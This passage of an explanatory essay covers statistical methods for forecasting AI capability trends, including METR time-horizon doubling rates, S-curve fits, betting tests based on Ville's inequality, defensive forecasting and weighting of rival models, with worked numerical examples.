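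Her new guess of more than 100 hours required about three doublings from 12 hours, or one every 108 days. This is almost exactly the pace METR reported in November. Yet the November reading was about 40 hours, well below what 12 hours in February would have grown to at that pace. Either the 12-hour starting point was too high, or the new tasks produce lower readings than the old ones. A forecaster who changes both the pace and the starting point after a single noisy reading can easily overcorrect.

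### The argument for an S-curve

None of Epoch AI's eight curves levels off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that a curve that levels off deserves just as much consideration. They fitted an S-curve, which rises at an increasing rate until an inflection point and then slows towards a ceiling. METR had also fitted an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future. Using data up to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, from November 2025, Ge and colleagues found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

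Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison favours the S-curve in several ways. The S-curve has an extra parameter, which helps because both curves were scored on the data they were fitted to. The error is calculated on the horizons themselves, so the few largest values dominate. The S-curve was fitted to minimise that error, while METR's exponential was fitted to minimise errors in the logarithm. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and present the S-curve as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

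Later readings make it possible to test the S-curve, which reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best horizons on METR's original tasks were 94 minutes in April 2025 and 109 in July, so an inflection point around then would put the ceiling at very roughly 200 minutes. Opus 4.5 had a reading of 289 minutes on the same tasks, although the lower end of its interval was 110. For Opus 4.6, even the lower end was 318 minutes. November's work week is 2,400 minutes, twelve times the ceiling, and a change of tasks can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

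Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complex model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model's abilities and one for reasoning. The curves' inflection points are in November 2024 and June 2026. The model stays close to METR's old exponential until about July 2026, when both would be near six hours, and then flattens. An S-curve can at most double after its inflection point, so the product could grow less than fourfold from there, to a ceiling below 24 hours. The November reading is above this ceiling too, though by a smaller margin and on different tasks.

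Evidence against a plateau also comes from outside the time-horizon series. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses METR's investigation of Anthropic, which used the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. The public report omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the explanation that AI is now the main cause of the speedup.

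Ge and colleagues' general argument is harder to refute than their dates. They proved that if several technologies each follow an S-curve and their effects multiply, the total can grow roughly exponentially until the last of them levels off. Progress could therefore plateau next year even after a long exponential record, unless a new source of improvement arrives.

Cotra's post describes how AI that speeds up AI research could break the trend. She estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, because the computing power for training did not grow faster. If researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She puts the increase in labour now needed at perhaps tenfold, because good ideas get harder to find. If this feedback continues, the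 next trend break will be upwards. Past data can't show whether that will happen, so the forecaster also needs a test that uses future results.

### Betting against a frozen trend

Unlike expanding-window validation, which ranks curves by their errors, a betting test limits the chance of rejecting a trend that is right. The forecaster first fixes the trend in advance by writing down its starting level, its pace and its median for each future date. A sceptic starts with a capital of 1 and bets that each new record will land above the median for its date. Each bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 if the sceptic is right and by 0.5 if not.

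In the prediction game, the sceptic spends half their capital in each round on tickets priced at 0.5. A win multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the trend is right, each bet is fair, because the average of these two factors is 1. Eight straight wins turn a starting capital of 1 into 1.5⁸, or 25.6, while seven turn it into only 17.1.

Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, implies that a sceptic who starts with a capital of 1 and bets against a correct trend has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Fair bets can't raise the sceptic's expected capital above 1 under any stopping rule, including one that stops the betting when the capital reaches 20. Because the capital can't be negative, a chance of more than 1 in 20 of reaching 20 would push its expected value above 1.

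The bound therefore holds whenever the sceptic stops, even if they stop because the results look impressive. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level limits false alarms to 5% only when the sample size is fixed in advance, so someone who repeats it after every new record will get more. The freedom to stop at any time makes the betting test less sensitive. If the trend is right, eight straight records above the median have a chance of 1 in 256, but from a capital of 25.6 we can conclude only that the chance of ever reaching it was at most 1 in 25.6.

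The multipliers 1.5 and 0.5 suit a sceptic who expects 75% of records to land above the median, because they are 75% and 25% divided by the 50% that the trend assigns to each side. A forecaster who also worries about a slowdown can put half the capital on "above" and half on "below", but it then takes ten straight wins on one side for the total to pass 20. The forecaster can also give each of Epoch AI's eight curves a median for every date, run a separate sceptic against each curve, and drop any curve whose sceptic's capital reaches 20. If one of the curves is right, it has at least a 95% chance of surviving. The forecaster can then weight the surviving curves by their track records.

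A forecaster in March 2025 could have started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumed that METR's seven-month doubling time would hold. Those forecasts compare with METR's later measurements on the original tasks as follows.

| Record | Released in 2025 | Frozen median | Reading | Sceptic's capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April | 66 min | 94 min | 1.5 |
| Grok 4 | July | 87 min | 109 min | 2.3 |
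| GPT-5 | August | 95 min | 138 min | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | November | 134 min | 173 min | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 136 min | 289 min | 7.6 |

Five wins out of five are weaker evidence against the old pace than they look, because 7.6 is well short of 20. How much the wins count also depends on what "the trend is right" means. If it means that systems scatter by chance around a fixed line, one system's gap above the line shouldn't carry over to the next. But developers build on their last system, so one strong release can put several later ones above the line.

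The forecaster could instead freeze only the pace and restart the line from each new reading. Grok 4 would then have needed 124 minutes and GPT-5.1 Codex Max 194, so the sceptic would have lost both bets and ended with 0.84. This version has the opposite weakness, because a reading that is high by luck makes the next bet hard to win. The evidence for a break in these five readings is therefore much weaker than the first calculation suggests. The forecaster has to choose between the two versions before the betting starts.

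### What spoils the test

Ville's inequality applies only if the forecaster sets each median and the sceptic places each bet before the reading comes in. Anyone who has already seen five readings can draw a line below all of them, bet on "above" and win every time. In the example, METR had published the seven-month pace before any of the five systems came out, but the decision to bet on "above" uses hindsight. If the sceptic had split the capital between both directions, they would have had 3.8 instead of 7.6. Choosing among several series afterwards also makes false alarms more likely. The chance of one can be as high as 20% if a sceptic tests four benchmarks whose trends all still hold and reports only the most striking result.

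Betting only on records causes a subtler problem, because a system must beat the previous best to count, which excludes low readings that would have counted against the sceptic. Suppose the trend is right, half of all new systems land above its median, and 70% beat the previous best, which was below the median. Then 0.5/0.7, or 71%, of the records are above the median. Each bet multiplies the capital by 1.21 on average, and after 16 bets the expected capital is above 20 even though the trend still holds. The five bets in the table have this flaw. To avoid it, the forecaster can name the systems that will count in advance, for instance every main release from three developers, or set a median for records that takes the previous best into account.

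Revised scores can change the outcome of bets that the sceptic has already won. A cut of 20%, the largest from METR's curve-fitting correction, would have brought Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max down to within a few minutes of their frozen medians. As with the milestone question, the simplest remedy is to settle each bet by the first published score. When the tasks change, the old trend line no longer applies, but the sceptic can keep the accumulated capital as long as the forecaster sets a new line for the new tasks before the next score arrives.

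### The delay before a break shows

Even a test without these flaws detects a break late. The sceptic needs at least eight records, and models set five on METR's original tasks in the nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about one every 55 days. At that rate, eight would take more than 14 months. If the doubling time had dropped from 196 days to 110 at the start, the old trend line would by then be too low by a factor of more than three.

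Eight straight wins are also the best case, and the first few bets would be close to coin tosses. Fifty-five days after such a break, the new pace puts the horizon only 16% above the old line. That gap is small compared with the measurement uncertainty, since the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from about half its estimated horizon to more than double. If 75% of records land above the old median, the capital takes about 23 records, or roughly three and a half years, to reach 20 at its average growth rate. If fewer than about 63% do, the sceptic loses money in the long run and needs smaller stakes.

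The test takes even longer to detect a break if the trend held for a while first. After ten records with five on each side of the median, the sceptic's capital is down to 0.24, and the sceptic then needs eleven straight wins to reach 20. Resetting the capital to 1 would be quicker, but each reset starts a new test with its own 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm.

If a late warning would do great harm, a planner can act at a lower level, such as 5, which takes four straight wins. The chance of a false alarm is then up to 1 in 5. Even this earlier warning may come too late for the month-long project. If a forecaster freezes the 3.6-month pace in early December 2026 and records keep arriving every 55 days, only three or four will come before 30 June 2027. Four straight wins would bring the sceptic's capital to 5.1 at about the time the question closes.

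## Making forecasts that stay calibrated whatever happens

A betting test can take more than a year to show that a trend has broken, and the forecaster still has to publish probabilities in the meantime. Defensive forecasting is a way to choose them without relying on the trend. The forecaster keeps a running measure of past errors and picks each new probability so that this measure can't get much worse, whether or not the event happens.

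### The simplest rule

Perdomo and Recht start with a forecaster who only wants the average forecast to match the average outcome. After each round, the forecaster adds the error (the outcome minus the forecast) to a running sum *S*. A positive sum means the forecasts have been too low overall, so the next forecast is 1 if *S* is positive and 0 otherwise.

If *e* is the next error, the square of the new sum is

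(*S* + *e*)² = *S*² + 2*Se* + *e*²

When *S* is positive, the forecast is 1 and *e* can only be 0 or −1. When *S* is zero or negative, the forecast is 0 and *e* can only be 0 or 1. In both cases *Se* is zero or negative, so *S*² grows by at most *e*², which is at most 1. After *T* rounds, *S*² is at most *T*, so the average forecast is within 1/√*T* of the average outcome. The argument covers both outcomes in every round, so it holds for any sequence of outcomes.

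Suppose the question each quarter is whether the best time horizon at least doubles, and the answers over six quarters are yes, yes, no, yes, no and yes.

| Quarter | Sum before | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Sum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

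The forecasts average 0.50 and the outcomes 0.67, a gap of 0.17, which is well inside the bound of 0.41. Yet five of the six forecasts were completely wrong, and the Brier score is 0.83. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

The sum after each round equals the latest outcome, so this is again the rule of repeating the last outcome, with its tighter bound of 1/*T*. No method can guarantee less than 1/(2*T*), because the last outcome arrives after the last forecast. By the chosen measure, this rule is within a factor of two of the best possible. But for a milestone that happens only once, it would forecast 0 right up to the arrival, so finding a useful method requires a more demanding measure.

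### Correcting several errors at once

The forecaster can correct many kinds of error with the same trick. They list features that their errors should be unrelated to, such as 1, *p* and *r*, where *p* is the forecast and *r* is 1 in quarters when a large developer has announced a new model and 0 otherwise. After each round, they multiply the error by each feature and add each result to that feature's running total. The total for 1 measures overall bias, the total for *p* gives more weight to errors on high forecasts, and the total for *r* measures bias in quarters with an announcement.

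To choose the next forecast, the forecaster looks for past rounds whose features resemble the current ones. The measure of resemblance is the inner product, which multiplies matching features and adds up the results. If Φ(*x*, *p*) is the list of features for a forecast *p* in circumstances *x*, the relevant summary of past errors is

*S*(*p*) = sum over past rounds *s* of ⟨Φ(*x*, *p*), Φ(*x*ₛ, *p*ₛ)⟩ × (*y*ₛ − *p*ₛ)

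The forecaster needs a *p* for which (*y* − *p*) × *S*(*p*) is zero or negative both when *y* is 0 and when *y* is 1. The search is short:

1. If *S*(1) is zero or positive, forecast 1.
2. Otherwise, if *S*(0) is zero or negative, forecast 0.
3. Otherwise *S* is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Find a point in between where it is zero, and forecast that.

The last step always succeeds if the features change continuously with *p*, because a continuous function can't get from positive to negative without passing through zero. The forecaster can find the crossing to within about a millionth by halving the interval twenty times.

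The proof of the bound closely follows the one for the simplest rule. The running totals form a vector, and each round adds a new error vector to it. The squared length of the new total is the squared length of the old total, plus twice the inner product of the old total and the new vector, plus the squared length of the new vector. The choice of *p* makes the inner product zero or negative. If no error vector is longer than *M*, the squared length grows by at most *M*² per round, so it is at most *M*²*T* after *T* rounds. The average error vector therefore has length at most *M*/√*T*.

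With the three features above, *M* is at most √3, or 1.73. Five years of quarterly forecasts (20 rounds) give a bound of 0.39, which is very loose for a probability. The bound falls to 0.17 after a hundred rounds and to 0.017 after ten thousand.

### Treating outcomes as coin flips

When the average error vector is small, the forecaster can, for many purposes, treat each past outcome as a coin flip with the stated probability. Perdomo and Recht prove this for any quantity whose dependence on the outcome is a weighted sum of the chosen features.

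Suppose a planner spends 5*p* million dollars on preparations each quarter and suffers damage of 20(1 − *p*) million if the event happens. If the event had probability *p*, the expected cost would be 5*p* + 20*p*(1 − *p*) million, which is 4.2 million at a forecast of 20%. The actual cost in a quarter differs from this by 20(1 − *p*)(*y* − *p*), which is 20 times the error *y* − *p* minus 20 times the error multiplied by *p*. Both terms average close to zero if the features include 1 and *p*. The planner can therefore budget from the forecasts alone, and the average cost will be close to the budget on any sequence of outcomes.

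For this planner and just these two features, the difference is guaranteed to be at most 40/√*T* million after *T* rounds, which is 4 million after 100 rounds and 0.4 million after 10,000. The result requires costs to change gradually with the forecast. It doesn't cover a planner who does nothing below 30% and everything above it, because that planner's cost jumps at 30%.

A forecaster who prepares for the worst gives up less than one might expect. Perdomo and Recht also show how to convert a defensive method into one for data from a stable distribution. The converted method randomly picks one of the forecasting rules the original method used along the way, and its expected error on new data is no larger than the bound on the original method's average error.

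### Calibration near each probability

The three features still allow large errors that cancel out. Forecasts of 20% could be too low and forecasts of 60% too high while every total stays near zero. To rule this out, the forecaster needs a separate feature for every small range of probabilities, so the list of features becomes infinite.

Kernels make this manageable. The search uses only the inner product between two rounds' features, and a kernel is a function that gives this number directly. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, the paper that gave the approach its name, used the kernel

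*k*(*p*, *p*ₛ) = exp(−(*p* − *p*ₛ)² ÷ 4*σ*²)

This is close to 1 when two forecasts are nearly the same and close to 0 when they are far apart. *σ* sets how close two forecasts must be to count as similar. Past errors then affect a new forecast mainly if they came from similar forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster has said 20% four times and 60% five times, and two events happened in each group. The errors add up to 1.2 at 20%, where the forecasts were too low, and to −1 at 60%, where they were too high. With *σ* = 0.1, *S*(*p*) is zero at about 41%, which becomes the next forecast. The following forecast is 48% if the event happens and 36% if it doesn't. These forecasts all fall between a range where events happened more often than stated and a range where they happened less often.

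Kernels can also compare the circumstances in which forecasts are made. Suppose half of all quarters have a major release, and the time horizon doubles in 60% of those quarters and never in the others. A forecaster who always says 30% is calibrated overall, but is 30 percentage points too low in release quarters and 30 too high in the rest. If the kernel also measures how similar two quarters are, errors from release quarters mostly affect forecasts for other release quarters, so forecasts rise for release quarters and fall for the others. The forecaster can add kernels to pursue several aims at once, such as calibration and a Brier score close to that of the best linear formula.

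These finer guarantees require far more data. Perdomo and Recht give a bound for a kernel that covers every smooth window of probabilities. For a window that reaches 5 points either side of 30%, the bound on total error is 7.3√*T*, where *T* is the number of forecasts made. After 10,000 forecasts, the bound is 730. If 1,000 of those forecasts were exactly 30%, their errors could add up to at most 700, even if every event happened, so the bound rules nothing out. After a million forecasts, with 100,000 at exactly 30%, those events could still happen 37% of the time without breaking the bound. Actual errors are usually much smaller than a worst-case bound, but nobody forecasting AI milestones will make enough forecasts for the proof alone to be reassuring at this level of detail.

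### The sequence that defeats exact calibration

Exact calibration means that events given a probability of exactly 30% happen 30% of the time in the long run, and likewise for every other probability. Statisticians turned to smooth windows only after finding that no fixed rule can guarantee this.

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that coherent Bayesian forecasters expect to be calibrated. Such forecasters start with a probability for every possible history and update it by the rules of probability. Dawid found the result troubling as well as reassuring, because forecasters whose record turns out to be miscalibrated can't adjust future forecasts to correct it without becoming incoherent. The conflict would disappear if some starting distribution were calibrated on every sequence of outcomes, which Dawid thought doubtful but not impossible.

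*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) shows in one page that no forecasting method can guarantee calibration if the chance of an event can depend on its forecast. In its example, the chance is *x* plus 50 points when the forecast *x* is 50% or less, and 100% minus *x* when the forecast is higher. Events given 30% then happen 80% of the time, and events given 70% happen 30% of the time. No forecast matches how often the events given that forecast happen. Dawid's sequence, in which the event happens exactly when its forecast is below 50%, also prevents calibration, without any chance involved.

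Neither construction requires anyone to be trying to make the forecasts fail. Suppose a government suspends large training runs whenever a published forecast gives at least a 50% chance that AI systems will pass a dangerous threshold that quarter, and that they pass it if, and only if, there is no suspension. The government's response to the forecasts then produces Dawid's sequence, in which every forecast of 50% or more is followed by no event and every lower forecast is followed by an event.

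It is less clear how often forecasters should expect such trouble. Belot proved in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* that every fixed forecasting system is miscalibrated on "typical" sequences, even if it only has to be calibrated separately for forecasts above and below 50%. The proof uses a game in which two players take turns adding outcomes to a sequence. One player can always spoil the forecaster's calibration by adding a long enough run of contrary outcomes at every turn. But "typical" is a topological term here and doesn't mean probable. If someone tosses a fair coin forever and a forecaster always says 50%, the forecaster is calibrated with probability one, although the sequences on which it fails are still typical in Belot's sense. The theorem therefore shows that the sequences on which a forecaster fails can't be dismissed as a few odd cases, but not that AI outcomes are likely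 to form such a sequence.

### Escaping by chance

In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) were the first to show that a forecaster who randomises can bring stated probabilities as close as desired to observed frequencies on any sequence of outcomes. Each outcome may depend on all past events and on the forecaster's method, but not on the current random draw.

Suppose that forecasts of 50% have been too low, with errors adding up to 2, and forecasts of 60% have been too high, with errors adding up to −1. The forecaster now chooses between them at random, saying 50% with probability 1/3 and 60% with probability 2/3. If the event happens, the new error is 0.5 or 0.4, and if it doesn't, the new error is −0.5 or −0.6. Multiplying each new error by the old total for the same forecast, and averaging over the random choice, gives about 0.07 in both cases. Saying 50% for certain would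 have given a product of 1 if the event happened. Spacing the permitted forecasts more closely makes the average smaller.

A forecaster needs very little randomness to stay calibrated whatever happens. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, showed that the forecasts chosen from at random in each round can be as close together as the forecaster likes, and that two are enough for yes-or-no questions. Perdomo and Recht describe a practical version that runs the kernel method and then rounds the result at random. If forecasts are rounded to multiples of 5%, unbiased rounding turns 89% into 90% with probability 0.8 and into 85% with probability 0.2.

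These methods again need a large number of rounds. According to Perdomo and Recht, the total calibration error of most of them grows in proportion to *T*^(2/3), where *T* is the number of rounds, so the average error shrinks only in proportion to 1/*T*^(1/3). Cutting the average error to a tenth therefore takes a thousand times as many forecasts. Forecasters can do better if they accept a fixed tolerance and count only errors beyond it. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, proved that the usual rate for randomised methods in that setting, 1/√*T*, is the best possible in general.

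The rule about timing is a bigger problem for AI forecasting, because forecasts are published so that developers and governments can read them before the outcome. If the government in the example waits for the announced number before deciding whether to suspend training, the random draw no longer keeps the forecaster calibrated, and Dawid's sequence makes the forecasts miscalibrated again.

### Escaping by continuity

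Vovk and colleagues let the forecaster announce a definite probability and instead restricted the sceptic, whose bets must change continuously with the forecast. Before each forecast, the sceptic announces how many tickets they would buy at every possible price. Vovk and colleagues proved that the forecaster can then stop the sceptic's capital from ever growing.

The proof is the three-step search in another form. If there is a price at which the sceptic would trade no tickets, the forecaster names that price and no bet takes place. For example, a sceptic who would buy 3 − 10*p* tickets at price *p* buys below 30% and sells above it, so the forecaster says 30%. If the sceptic would buy at every price, the forecaster says 100%, and a ticket that costs 1 can't make a profit. If the sceptic would sell at every price, the forecaster says 0%, and the sceptic gets nothing for the tickets but may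 have to pay out on them.

Every continuous betting test therefore yields a forecasting method that passes it. If the sceptic divides their capital among many small bets, each against a different narrow range of forecasts, the resulting method is calibrated near every probability. Vovk traces the continuous version of this idea to a 1976 paper by Leonid Levin, and several groups later rediscovered it.

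Against Dawid's sequence, the method produces forecasts that approach 50%. The event happens when the forecast is 49.99% and doesn't happen when it is 50.01%, so the forecasts are still not exactly calibrated. But someone who can read forecasts only to a limited precision sees a long run of 50% forecasts and finds that about half of the events happened. Vovk and colleagues conclude that no such observer could detect the failure. Oakes's rule also depends on a jump, since the true chance drops from 100% to 50% as the forecast passes 50%. If the chance changed continuously with the forecast, some forecast would always equal the chance it produces.

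The theorem excludes rules with a sharp threshold, such as the government's, under which officials would treat forecasts of 49.99% and 50.01% very differently. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, defend this exclusion by arguing that the benefits and harms of acting are almost equal near a sensible threshold, so either choice is acceptable. Decision-makers therefore lose little by changing their response gradually around the threshold, and if they do so, they need only continuous calibration.

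In return, the continuous method lets the forecaster publish forecasts in advance, because its guarantee holds even if everyone knows the forecast before the outcome. A randomised forecast loses its guarantee if people learn the random draw beforehand. The continuous method is therefore better for probabilities that developers and governments may act on, provided that their policies don't depend on a single threshold. A government that tightened its limits step by step as the forecast rose from 40% to 60% would be much easier to forecast for than one that suspended everything at 50%.

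Foster and Hart also explain why an organisation would want calibrated forecasts. A large online retailer's old forecasting model made predictions that were too low, so its purchasing team learned to order more than forecast. When a more accurate and calibrated model replaced it, the retailer lost money until the team stopped correcting the forecasts. Planners can take calibrated forecasts at face value and don't have to relearn what the numbers mean each time the model changes. But calibration isn't evidence of skill, since a forecaster who says 50% every time can also be calibrated.

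### Tests on changing data

Vovk and colleagues tested their kernel method on a simulated sequence with two abrupt breaks. Each of the first 1,000 outcomes had a 50% chance of being 1, the next 1,000 were all 0, and the last 1,000 were all 1. During the random stretch, the method's forecasts were almost the same as those of a standard rule based on the overall frequency so far. After the first break, the method's forecasts fell fairly quickly, while the overall frequency would still have been about 25% at the end of the zeros. After the second break, they rose towards 1 but paused around 50%. The method does not explicitly model trend breaks, but once its low forecasts start failing, the errors push the next forecasts out of that range.

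Yes-or-no questions discard much of the information in a METR reading, so a forecaster may prefer to state a whole distribution for the next time horizon. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx and Kuleshov, 2024) extends the guarantee to such forecasts. The result covers any measure of error that is bounded in each round, has an expected value of zero when the outcome is drawn from the forecast distribution, and changes continuously with the forecast. After *T* rounds, the square of the average error is at most *B*/*T*, where *B* is the largest squared error possible in one round.

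The extension works only if the possible outcomes lie in a bounded range. Before the first round, someone forecasting AI time horizons would have to set a ceiling that no reading can exceed. Log loss also fails the first condition because it has no upper limit, but the forecaster can get around this by cutting off extreme values.

Finding the right forecast is also harder than with yes-or-no questions, and for some kinds of calibration no efficient exact method is likely to exist. Marx and Kuleshov therefore built an approximate method, called ORCA, which adjusts another model's forecasts. ORCA doesn't guarantee calibration, but before each outcome it calculates how much worse the calibration record could get, so the user knows when the forecasts are no longer protected against miscalibration.

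Tests of ORCA covered 1,000 rounds each of hourly wind power in Texas and monthly sunspot counts, with four forecasting models for each. Calibration error fell in all eight cases, by between 13% and 92%. The error of the average prediction rose in six cases, by up to 12%, and fell in two.

Isotonic recalibration, a common alternative to ORCA, learns from the record how stated probabilities have compared with actual frequencies, then applies the same correction to the next forecast. It made calibration worse in five of the eight cases, including all four with sunspots. A correction fitted to the past can easily do harm when the pattern of errors changes. ORCA also had lower calibration error than the other methods when Marx and Kuleshov chose each outcome to make the record as bad as possible. In a simulation, its forecasts reduced a wind farm operator's losses from promising the wrong amount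 of power.

The newest experiments concern accuracy more than calibration. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, August 2026) applies the approach to boosting, which combines many weak prediction rules into a strong one. Earlier online boosters train many learners on the stream of data, but the new method, the Defensive Booster, needs only one. In each round, it chooses the forecast so that its errors become unrelated to both the weak rules and the forecasts themselves. This requirement is looser than calibration near every probability, and the method can meet it in fewer rounds.

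The method has two guarantees. First, on any sequence, its Brier score is close to that of the best weighted sum of the weak rules, as long as the weights are not too large. Second, its errors shrink towards zero if some weak rule beats guessing under every weighting of the rounds that doesn't put nearly all the weight on a few. The second guarantee also helps diagnose failure. If errors stay high, the rounds with the worst mistakes show where none of the weak rules had much predictive value. The forecaster then needs better information, because combining the same rules differently would not help.

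Noarov and Roth ran the method on four public datasets in their original order, with all settings fixed beforehand. They compared its Brier scores with those of several other methods, including a weighted average of four boosters with 100 learners each.

| Question | Defensive Booster | Average of four boosters | One learner, no boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a bank's client open a term deposit? | 0.0800 | 0.0790 | 0.0845 |
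| Will the electricity price in New South Wales go up? | 0.0772 | 0.1006 | 0.1957 |
| Will a flight be late? | 0.2094 | 0.2094 | 0.2190 |
| Is an office occupied? | 0.0071 | 0.0101 | 0.0396 |

The Defensive Booster was clearly best on electricity prices and office occupancy, nearly tied on flights and slightly behind on bank clients. The 100-learner boosters took 20 to 66 times as long per round. On artificial data, the Defensive Booster stayed close to whichever older type of booster suited the problem. In one test where 35% of the outcomes were coin flips, the best rival scored 0.1933 and the Defensive Booster 0.1965 (lower is better), while boosters designed for problems with a perfect answer scored between 0.2467 and 0.2963.

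A second version extends both guarantees to every unbroken stretch of rounds, but requires running 16 to 20 learners. This matters when the process changes, because a good average over the whole record can hide a long period of poor performance. Noarov and Roth tested this version on insect-sensor data with five patterns of change, some abrupt and some gradual or recurring. It had lower errors than the basic version on four patterns and about equal errors on the fifth.

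These results are good evidence that defensive methods can forecast well as well as satisfy a bound. But they come from settings where the same question recurs many times, along with useful information for answering it. In 2025, METR's original series had a new record about every 55 days, and at that rate the 1,000 rounds of the wind test would take 150 years. An AI forecaster can get more rounds from other benchmarks and, to a lesser extent, from ladders of thresholds.

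### The guarantee and the belief

Foster and Hart think "backcasting" would be a better name for this kind of forecasting, because the forecaster is repairing a track record, not predicting the next event. Perdomo and Recht likewise call the calculation behind a forecast and the belief that the past will continue "effectively independent". The bounds on defensive forecasts depend only on the calculation. The 41% forecast in the earlier example was computed from nine past errors and a kernel, and it would have been the same for rain or free throws.

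A forecaster who believes that METR's doubling time will persist can include the trend's prediction among the features. The bound on the errors will hold even if the trend breaks. But the forecasts will distinguish quarters with a doubling from quarters without one only if the features carry information about what comes next, and no bound can guarantee that they do.

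## Combining rival models when the best one changes

A forecaster who picks one of several rival growth curves depends on it staying the best. In prediction with expert advice, the forecaster instead combines the forecasts of several experts, which can be models, rules or people, and gives more weight to those that have done well. Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues, in *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice*, describe the pool of experts as replacing the usual statistical assumptions. The forecaster assumes nothing about the data and is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the best expert in the pool.

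### One round with four models

Suppose a forecaster uses four models to predict each quarter whether the best time horizon will pass some threshold. The first uses METR's original seven-month doubling time. The second uses the four-month doubling time that the LessWrong post *METR time horizons* gives for the 2024–25 trend. The third is an S-curve like the one Ge and colleagues fitted, and the fourth is a faster-than-exponential curve like the one in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). Suppose their probabilities for this quarter's threshold, invented for this example, are 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.8.

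Freund, Schapire and colleagues, in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, set out the standard method:

1. Give each model a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Forecast the weighted average of the models' probabilities.
3. After the outcome, multiply each weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

With equal weights, the combined forecast is (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.8) ÷ 4, or 0.425. If the horizon passes the threshold, the faster-than-exponential model's weight becomes 0.25 × 0.8 ÷ 0.425, or about 47%.

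| Model | Probability given | Weight before | Weight after a yes | Weight after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling | 0.2 | 25% | 11.8% | 34.8% |
| Four-month doubling | 0.6 | 25% | 35.3% | 17.4% |
| S-curve | 0.1 | 25% | 5.9% | 39.1% |
| Faster than exponential | 0.8 | 25% | 47.1% | 8.7% |

This is Bayes' rule applied to the models, but the forecaster doesn't need to believe any of them is true. Freund and colleagues treat the weights simply as numbers that the method tracks.

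### Why the combination stays close to the best model

Suppose the models give the same four probabilities next quarter and the answer is again yes. With the new weights, the combined forecast is 0.618, so the combined probability of two yes answers is 0.425 × 0.618, or 0.2625. The four models' individual probabilities of two yes answers are 0.04, 0.36, 0.01 and 0.64, which also average 0.2625.

This is no coincidence. Each rescaling divides by the combined probability of what just happened, so the divisions cancel when the forecaster multiplies the rounds together. If *P*ⱼ is the probability that model *j* gave to the whole sequence of outcomes, then after any number of rounds

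*P*(combination) = (*P*₁ + … + *P*ₙ) ÷ *N* ≥ *P*(best) ÷ *N*

The inequality holds because an average of *N* numbers, none of them negative, is at least 1/*N* of the largest. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

total log loss of the combination ≤ total log loss of the best model + ln *N*

With four models, the combination's total log score is at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, below the best model's. This bound doesn't grow with the number of rounds, so over 40 rounds it averages 0.035 nats per round.

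Perdomo and Recht derive the same bound from defensive forecasting. For squared errors, they get a total of at most ½ ln *N*, or 0.69 for four models. Their arithmetic is slightly different and would make the first forecast 0.443 instead of 0.425. Chernov and colleagues found that expert weighting and defensive forecasting lead to identical procedures in this setting. They also showed that defensive forecasting still works if an expert's forecast depends continuously on the combined one. An analyst who always forecasts a little above the published number could therefore join the pool.

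When a forecast covers several thresholds, one reading can settle them all, so it should change the models' weights only once. Suppose one model gives probabilities of 65%, 10% and 1% that the reading will reach 80, 160 and 320 hours, and another gives 95%, 70% and 20%. The reading turns out to be 350 hours. A result above 320 hours is 20 times as likely under the second model (20% against 1%), but a forecaster who updated the weights separately for each threshold would multiply the three ratios and favour the second model by a factor of about 205. To avoid this, the forecaster should use each model's probabilities for the intervals that the thresholds define, and update only on the interval in which the reading falls.

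### The slow response to a trend break

The ln *N* bound compares the combination with the best single model over the whole record, which is a weak standard when progress changes pace. Suppose the four models keep giving the same probabilities, the answer is no for ten quarters, and then a trend break makes every answer yes. By the break, the S-curve has 76% of the weight and the faster-than-exponential model has about one part in 4.5 million. Each yes multiplies the faster-than-exponential model's weight relative to the S-curve's by eight, but that weight starts so low that the combined forecast stays below 50% until after eight yes answers in a row.

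The combination's guarantee holds throughout. Over the 18 quarters, the combination has a log loss of 14.5 nats, only 1.2 more than the best single model, the four-month doubling. But someone who used the S-curve before the break and the faster-than-exponential model afterwards would have had a log loss of only 2.8 nats.

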